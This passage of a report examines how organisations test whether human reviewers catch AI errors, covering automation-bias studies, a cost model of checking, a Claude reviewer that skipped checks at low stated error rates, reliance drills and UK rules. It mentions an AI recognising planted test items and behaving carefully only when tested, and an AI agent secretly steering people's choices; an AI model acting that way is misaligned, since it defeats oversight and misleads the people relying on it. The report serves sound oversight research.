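CORA's citations seem to have affected which advice the doctors followed. When CORA was wrong and a doctor thought none of its sources supported its answer, the doctor kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When the doctor thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A doctor who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support in the sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

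Asking reviewers for an answer first also changes the task. It makes them think about the case, which inattentive reviewers don't do, and they may be less willing to change an answer they have committed to. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, much less than in Dratsch's experiment. An organisation whose staff see the AI's proposal first shouldn't expect catch rates as good as those from experiments in which people judge first.

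It is less clear that judging first improves the final decision. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

### Not looking, or looking and believing

A person who knows enough to catch an error can still miss it, either because they never looked at the evidence or because they looked and believed the AI anyway. More time helps the first kind of reviewer but may do nothing for the second.

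In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms again after seeing an AI's output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These self-reports are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they changed their minds.

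Scoring rules can blur the difference further. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a resident as showing automation bias whenever their answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, so the measured rate of bias can be high even if nobody paid attention to the AI.

People also notice errors without acting on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. They detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). This was mostly the correct response, because an expert whose own rating was sound had no reason to change it. But in a job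 where the reviewer must reject the AI's output when it is wrong, someone who doubts the output and approves it anyway has missed the error. A test should therefore record doubts separately from the final decision.

Varying the share of wrong outputs is a more objective test of whether reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will miss it however common such errors are. If the same reviewer catches a larger share of errors when they become more common, or when researchers say they are more common, something other than lack of knowledge was limiting detection. The experiment also needs correct outputs, to check whether the reviewer has only become more willing to object.

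Telling people that an AI could be wrong has some effect on what they notice. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, about 200 people sorted images with the help of a biased AI. Of those who had been warned, 93% said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. The warned group estimated the AI's error rate at 24% and the other group at 21%, a difference small enough to be chance. People can notice errors without rejecting each one, so these figures are not catch rates.

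### One session and months of work

These experiments lasted a single session or a few, and they contained far more errors than a good AI makes:

| Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs | Result when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,339 Greek teachers | 100% (one each) | 1.6 points from the deserved mark of 8 | 1.4 points if a colleague gave the wrong mark |
| 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten right ones | 20% to 46% right | About 80% when the AI was right |
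| 9 readers of brain scans | Probably half | 23% to 63% right | 60% to 63% without the AI |
| 44 doctors in Pakistan | 50% | 76% right over all cases | 90.5% with error-free advice |
| 46 doctors in dermatology | 12.5% (not planted) | 34% right | 52% before seeing the AI's answer |
| Experts rating teaching videos | 25% | 29% to 55% detected | None |

Researchers make a large share of the suggestions wrong because with a smaller share, participants would have to review many more cases. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, a radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions, which Dratsch's participants saw in 40. The prevalence effect suggests that people would catch fewer errors at 1%. None of these experiments asked programmers to review AI-written code, but Anthropic's test of Claude Code users came closer to real conditions, with one dangerous command in a whole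 session.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions. Only 51 of them dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm repeatedly. To describe such changes, Wang and Baiocchi define several effects, each measured at the same point in time:

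- The immediate effect compares people who get help for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had help all along with people who get it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help after long use with people who never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect of the algorithm. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors without AI, 60% on the day they first get an AI's suggestions, and 40% after six months. The immediate effect is a loss of 10 percentage points, and the habituation effect is a loss of a further 20. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect, so an organisation that relied on it would expect its reviewers to catch 60% of errors when they would catch only 40% after six months.

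To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the algorithm for the whole trial and others not at all, while the rest start or stop using it on different dates chosen at random. By planting errors in each group's work, an organisation could tell whether six months with the AI had made its reviewers worse at catching errors or whether they would have got worse anyway. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, which is a problem for products that companies update every few weeks.

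Habituation could also help. People who see an algorithm make mistakes early on tend to rely on it less afterwards, and some learn when to trust it. Planted errors could reduce reliance too, because a reviewer who catches several wrong outputs in the first week may conclude that the AI is worse than it is. How the behaviour of the reviewers in the table would change over months is largely unknown, because none of those experiments ran long enough to show it.

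### How much checking is worthwhile

One reason to expect attention to fall as an AI improves is that checking becomes less worthwhile. Lijo (2026) works this out in *Counting the Bandages*, using a model from the wartime theory of searching for submarines and other targets.

In the model, a reviewer receives a draft that contains an error with probability p. If there is an error, finding it takes t minutes on average, and the chance of still not having found it shrinks by the same proportion every minute. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, while one that gets through costs c minutes later on. The reviewer should continue until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. That gives a threshold and a checking time:

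p₀ = t / (c − R)

V = t · ln(p / p₀)

If the AI's error rate p is below a threshold p₀, checking isn't worthwhile. Above p₀, the best checking time V grows with the logarithm of p, and a reviewer who checks for V minutes catches a fraction 1 − p₀/p of the errors.

Lijo's example has t at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 600 minutes, which makes p₀ 0.85%. With these values, the model gives:

| AI's error rate (p) | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
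|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer's catch rate falls sharply, but the number of errors that get through stays the same. A manager who tracked only the catch rate would think the reviewers had stopped doing their job, when they had responded sensibly to a better AI. Until the AI is good enough that checking it isn't worthwhile, the improvement only saves reviewers time. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the AI's error rate.

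This doesn't justify every fall in attention. The reviewer in the model takes into account the full loss from a missed error, but in practice that loss often falls on somebody else. If the reviewer loses only an hour of their own time for each miss, p₀ rises to 10%, and it makes sense for them to approve everything from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Fifty errors per 1,000 drafts would then get through, six times as many as the organisation wants.

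Overrating the AI has a similar effect. A reviewer who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value, when the true rate is above 8.5%, saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Underrating the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that too much suspicion wastes less time than too much trust.

The model also helps show when planting errors would be worthwhile. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the organisation plants enough errors to raise the rate reviewers see to 5%. If reviewers treat planted errors like real ones, they check each draft for 8.9 minutes instead of 0.8 and catch 83% of the real errors instead of 15%. Per 100 drafts, that takes about 800 more minutes of checking and prevents damage equivalent to about 400 minutes. Planting errors to keep reviewers alert is thus a loss if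 they were already checking the right amount. It can be worthwhile if they check too little because they overrate the AI or don't bear the consequences of its errors.

The exact results depend on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft and no false alarms. Lijo finds that the logarithmic rule fails if the time needed to find errors follows a different pattern. The conclusion that overrating the AI makes work faster and worse holds for any such pattern.

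### An AI reviewer that checks everything or nothing

Lijo tested two predictions of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that a smaller Claude model had written about three companies, each with nine figures from recent financial filings. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time, so the number of lookups measured how hard it checked.

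The prompt set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. In 120 reviews, Lijo varied the error rate and told the reviewer what it was. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of these reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but hardly any single review had an intermediate number.

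When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so partial checking would have helped. But Lijo estimates that making one lookup instead of none or nine would have saved less than a minute per brief at an error rate of 2% and about four minutes at 5%, so the all-or-nothing policy was only slightly worse in this task.

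The switch is more of a problem for anyone who tests such a reviewer with planted errors. If the organisation plants errors in 10% of briefs and the reviewer knows that rate, it will check every brief and catch every error. If the organisation then stops planting and tells the reviewer that 2% of briefs contain errors, it will leave most briefs unchecked. A perfect score at one error rate is therefore almost no evidence of how the reviewer will perform at another.

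In a further test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it caught only 3 and made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews. When Lijo gave the same false rate but also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, it caught 5. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

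In all of these misses, the reviewer had not looked up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. When it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure in all 20 cases. The software logged every lookup, and these logs separate inattention from inability unusually clearly. People who review AI output in software leave similar traces, such as which files or sources they open, though opening a source doesn't prove that they read it.

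The experiment covers one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its prompt, so it isn't direct evidence about people. Human reviewers rarely know the AI's error rate or the cost of a miss, and they get tired. The model's detection rate also varied with the kind of planted error. It caught 89% of figures taken from another company, which made the same number appear twice in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

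Lijo also planned to test whether the reviewer caught natural errors as well as planted ones, but the smaller model made none in 140 briefs. If the briefs count as independent, its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check is worthwhile only at 4.5% or above, so the review could have been skipped. For an AI whose errors are as serious as those in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.85%, and showing with the same confidence that its error rate is below that would take 352 checked drafts without an error.

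## Running the tests where AI prepares the work

An employer can test its staff by putting mistakes into a few of the AI's drafts before anyone reviews them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill.

### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant if they try to follow an AI's advice on a problem that they would solve better alone. A drill deliberately makes the AI worse and records whether the user still follows it. An investigator can edit the AI's answer by hand or instruct the model to give a convincing wrong one. In a demonstration, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o Mini usually gave the right diagnosis for a patient's heart sounds, but gave the wrong one under such an instruction.

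The procedure has five steps:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake should not be too obvious, but it has to make the AI's answer worse than the user's own would have been. Where any error is unacceptable, a small one will do. Where speed also matters, a quick answer with a minor flaw may still beat a slow perfect one, so somebody has to judge how big the mistake must be. If nobody can, the investigators use mistakes of several sizes.
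2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work shows how people normally behave, but it can do harm if nobody stops it in time. Where investigators can't be confident of stopping it, they should use a training environment. Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill in live nuclear command and control.
3. **Run the drill.**
4. **Look for harm.** Investigators correct any damage and talk to the users afterwards. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, grow too sceptical of the AI, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.
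5. **Correct over-reliance.** A user who fails gets a warning, and one who keeps failing takes a course. If many people fail, the organisation changes how it makes the decisions or, at the extreme, stops using the AI.

Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one email in a thousand, the AI adds a small but medically important mistake. The software prevents doctors from sending emails during the drill, and a doctor with an urgent reply can suspend the drills. A doctor who tries to send the faulty email learns about the mistake immediately.

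Altering one email draft in a thousand gives too few tests to judge a doctor. A doctor who reviews 30 drafts a day would see about seven altered ones a year. A doctor who catches 80% of such mistakes has about a four in five chance of missing at least one of the seven. Flagging people after a single miss, as Hunter and colleagues propose, would therefore flag most good doctors within a year.

The drill also doesn't measure how the user would have done alone, which the definition of over-reliance depends on. It would flag as over-reliant people like the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study who were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer. To separate ignorance from over-reliance, an organisation also has to give its reviewers similar cases without the AI's draft.

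Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would use it, and a third would use it but also get one or two altered answers, followed by feedback. This would test the drill as a remedy. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health suggests the effect could be small.

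### Whether anyone has run one

No organisation seems to have published results from a reliance drill on its own staff during ordinary work. Anthropic's test of Claude Code users came close, but it used paid testers in an artificial environment.

AI developers have an obvious reason to test their human reviewers with planted errors, because their own AI agents now do much of their research. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, planted failures in real records of AI agents' work to see what the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools would miss. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), who work at Apollo, report this test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who check the work after such monitors.

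They want governments to ask AI developers what share of planted flaws gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo already does this kind of testing, so it would probably benefit from such a rule. Governments would also learn little from this figure about how well the people review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. If the company planted 1,000 flaws in a week, the monitors flagged all of them, and people read 50 flagged transcripts chosen at random, there would be at best an even chance that a person saw any of the flaws. Anthropic filters the flagged transcripts before people see them, so the real chance could be higher, but the result would still depend mostly on software.

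To test the people, the company would have to plant flawed transcripts among the 50 they read each week. Planting five a week would add 10% to their work, and it would take ten weeks to collect 50 results.

### What regulators say

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and publishes a toolkit for organisations that want to audit their use of AI. On the toolkit's *Human review* page, the ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override the AI, write a test plan with a sample size and an acceptable error rate, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and report the results to senior managers.

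Under "Options to consider", the page also suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, the sentence describes giving false information to a reviewer who has rejected the AI's answer, to test whether they stand by a correct judgement. That would test resistance to pressure but never reach reviewers who approve everything. The sentence may instead mean that reviewers receive misleading output to test whether they disagree with it, which is a reliance drill. The ICO says the exercise ensures that reviewers' input is meaningful, and a reliance drill serves that purpose better. An organisation that tries only one of the two should choose the drill, because it tests every reviewer.

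The quality of review has legal consequences in Britain. New rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, they apply to a decision about a person if it has legal or similarly significant effects and is made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to review it. An organisation whose reviewers approve everything unread may therefore be making automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

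Organisations find it hard to show that their reviewers do more than that. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment, lists this as a key challenge from its discussions with stakeholders. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% said they did so significantly. A catch rate would be better evidence than these self-reports, but organisations have a reason not to measure it, because a low rate would document their own failure.

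The guidance is not final. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and will use it to prepare a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a separate call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November, will also inform the code.

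The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Hunter and colleagues suggest that this duty might require organisations to test for over-reliance. That goes further than the Act's wording, since a provider could make users aware of the tendency without testing whether they catch errors. The duty's start date depends on the kind of system.

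### Planted faults as an indicator of oversight

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) goes further than the regulators by proposing catch rates as regular indicators of whether human oversight works. The article is about software security, where AI models increasingly write the code, defend it and attack it to find weaknesses.

Ghanem proposes testing a reviewer's competence by measuring how many planted faults they find without help. The organisation would also monitor vigilance during ordinary work by tracking the reviewer's catch rate over time and comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This combination resembles the annual image test and threat image projection at US airports. Unlike a reliance drill, it also measures how the reviewer does alone.

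Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but this is true only after enough decisions. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, 50 decisions have a 61% chance of containing no error, and 300 decisions have a 5% chance.

The article's most useful idea for anyone who plants errors is a ratio:

ρ = (share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses) / (share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses)

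If ρ is 1, planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, so the catch rate on planted errors is a fair estimate of the catch rate on real ones. Ghanem expects ρ to be above 1 when a reviewer and an AI have similar blind spots. Suppose half of an office's cases are easy, and on those the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. On the hard half, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 50% of errors. Errors planted evenly across all cases would give a miss rate of 30%. The AI's own errors are mostly in the hard cases, so the reviewer misses 43% of them, and ρ is 43/30, or about 1.4.

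Ghanem developed the ratio mainly for AI systems that check other AI systems, but applies it to people too. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before forming their own view may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem predicts a higher ρ for them than for a reviewer who judges first. Ghanem also predicts that when there are very many decisions, auditing a sample of low-risk ones will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. The article reports no experiments, so both predictions are untested.

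### A programme for 10,000 decisions a month

Suppose an office uses an AI to draft 10,000 decisions a month, such as replies to benefit claims. Ten reviewers check about 1,000 each. Managers think the AI is wrong about 2% of the time, which would mean about 200 wrong drafts a month.

The office plants 100 known-bad drafts and 50 known-good ones a month. If the team catches 70 of the 100 bad drafts, its true catch rate for such errors is probably between 60% and 78%. Catching 210 of 300 over a quarter narrows the range to 65–75%. Each reviewer sees only about 120 planted bad drafts a year, so a reviewer who catches 70% of them over a full year could have a true rate anywhere from 61% to 77%. At seven minutes per draft, the planted drafts take the team about 18 hours a month. They raise the share of bad drafts only from 2% to about 3%, so they measure attention but do little to improve it.

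**What to plant.** The best source is the AI's own past errors, with names and details changed. The office fills gaps by altering good drafts, and it must remove information as well as insert mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written clinical summaries contained invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and uses these figures to argue that such errors are too rare to notice one by one. About 70% of the errors in that study were omissions, which a programme that planted only false statements would not test.

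The known-good items should go through the same editing as the bad ones, but with harmless changes. If reviewers reject them more often than they wrongly reject ordinary drafts, the editing probably leaves traces. The test's makers also have to check that these items are good. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI checks on AI-written code, with 65 planted defects and 69 changes meant to be free of defects. Some of the AI models rejected many of the supposedly defect-free changes, but most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses.

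A quality officer makes the test items and keeps the answer key. This officer doesn't report to the reviewers' manager or to the team that runs the AI. A second person checks each item by solving it without seeing the answer. If each item takes half an hour to make and check, 150 items a month take 75 hours, about half of a full-time job. The officer assigns each item to one reviewer at a random time, to make the tests harder to recognise.

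The office has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Rejecting the draft because of the planted error counts, and so does correcting the error or sending the draft to a colleague with that concern. The office records rejections for unrelated reasons separately. In the astrophysics test, an AI model checked the reasons and found that 44 of 46 rejections named the planted defect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a similar rule for a study in which 20 people reviewed an AI's plan and data analysis, which contained eight planted defects. A catch counted only if the researchers could tie it to words the participant had written.

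Planted drafts concern invented people with no real address or bank account. The software also holds every approved decision for a short time and checks its number against the officer's list of planted items before releasing it. Even if the hold fails, a decision on a planted draft cannot reach a real person or account. If the office instead alters a real person's case, it uses a copy and sends the real draft to another reviewer without delay. The office must also keep planted items out of its statistics and any data it uses to improve the AI.

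Reviewers know the programme exists, and each sees the correct answer immediately after handling a planted item. Their manager sees only the team's result, and senior managers see that result every quarter next to the estimated number of wrong decisions. The officer looks at individual results only after a year, to offer help to anyone far below the rest.

**What result triggers action.** Managers should start from the number of wrong decisions they can tolerate. If that number is T, the AI drafts N decisions and a share p of them is wrong, the team needs a catch rate of at least

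h = 1 − T/(p·N)

If the office tolerates 60 wrong approvals a month, the team needs to catch 70% of errors. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, 40% is enough. If it gets worse and is wrong 4% of the time, the team needs to catch 85%. A fixed 70% target would therefore be too strict if the AI improved and too lax if it got worse.

The table shows how the office could respond if the target is 70%. The cut-offs are the scores at which the 95% interval lies entirely above or below the target.

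| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A planted item gets past the hold | Stop planting until the cause is clear |
| A reviewer misses one item | Show them the error and do nothing else |
| The team catches 226 or more of 300 in a quarter | Carry on |
| The team catches 195 to 225 | Plant more items next quarter |
| The team catches 194 or fewer | Add a second check for serious decisions, then look for the cause |

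When the score is too low, the software's logs can help find the cause. If reviewers approved the planted drafts without opening the claimant's file, they probably have too many cases or trust the AI too much. Reviewers who opened the file and still missed the error may need training or a clearer screen.

**Checking the planted items against real errors.** Every month an experienced colleague also rechecks 300 randomly chosen approvals. Suppose the colleague finds 43 wrong decisions among the 3,600 approvals rechecked in a year, and that reviewers approve 9,810 drafts a month and correctly reject 140. About 117 wrong decisions a month then get through, so the reviewers miss about 46% of the AI's errors. If they miss 30% of the planted ones, ρ is 1.5 and the planted errors are too easy to catch. The sample of 43 errors is small, but even the low end of the interval gives a miss rate of 38%.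 The office should then add the errors found in the recheck to its stock of planted errors, and use the recheck to estimate the miss rate in the meantime.

The recheck resembles a measure in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that companies track defects in AI-generated work, how serious they are and how long they take to surface. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and reports of near misses. These measures take less effort than planting errors, but they can't reveal errors that nobody noticed.

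### Limits when an AI prepares the queue

An AI that handles the queue may be able to tell planted items from real ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test of AI code review in which researchers planted fabricated claims for a language model to score. The claims' identifiers contained the word "SEED", which the model could read, and this may explain its perfect score on them. In an office, an AI that recognises planted drafts could mark them as doubtful for the reviewer, or be careful only when it detects a test. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

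Adding the items after the AI has finished, and keeping the list where the AI can't read it, reduces this risk but limits the test to errors in the finished draft. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, give the example of an AI that ranks hospitals for a drug trial. If one part of the system fails to pass on the hospitals' current capacity, the final ranking will still look plausible. A reviewer can't catch this unless the screen shows what information the system used. To test for such errors, an organisation has to plant them at the earlier step. If every reviewer misses them, it should fix the screen before blaming the reviewers.

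Reviewers may also pass the checking to another AI, and the catch rate then depends on which tool they choose. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, so two equally careless reviewers using different tools could have very different scores. Litvak did not count false positives, so the best system may also have raised the most false alarms.

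An office that cares only about stopping errors could let reviewers check the work with AI, but its catch rate would no longer measure human judgement, which is what the British rules address. The catch rate may also be too high. If the checking AI has similar blind spots to the drafting AI, it will miss a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones. Banning such tools may just lead reviewers to hide their use, so an office does better to approve one, record when reviewers use it and report those results separately.

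Planted errors can only represent kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Even combined, the systems in Litvak's test missed seven errors, all of them deletions from a paper. A person who plants only errors they would notice themselves will leave out such cases. The catalogue also goes out of date when the developer updates the model, because a new version can make different mistakes. Rechecking approvals finds some of the new mistakes, but only those the rechecker can recognise.

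Some work has no agreed right answer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, measured accuracy against labels that people had assigned, and acknowledges that these labels are judgements and may be wrong. An office that plants only clear errors will not learn how reviewers handle less clear ones.

An organisation can test how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers even on disputed cases. It gives all the reviewers the same cases, but half see drafts that grant each claim and half see drafts that refuse it. If 90% of reviewers approve the draft in both groups, the first group grants 90% of claims and the second grants 10%. The AI's recommendation accounts for that difference, whatever the right answer was. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

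Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and measuring how often people override them. But senior staff may disagree about whether a proposal is flawed, and they probably make too few such decisions a year for a precise estimate. If they rejected four out of five planted proposals, for example, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%.
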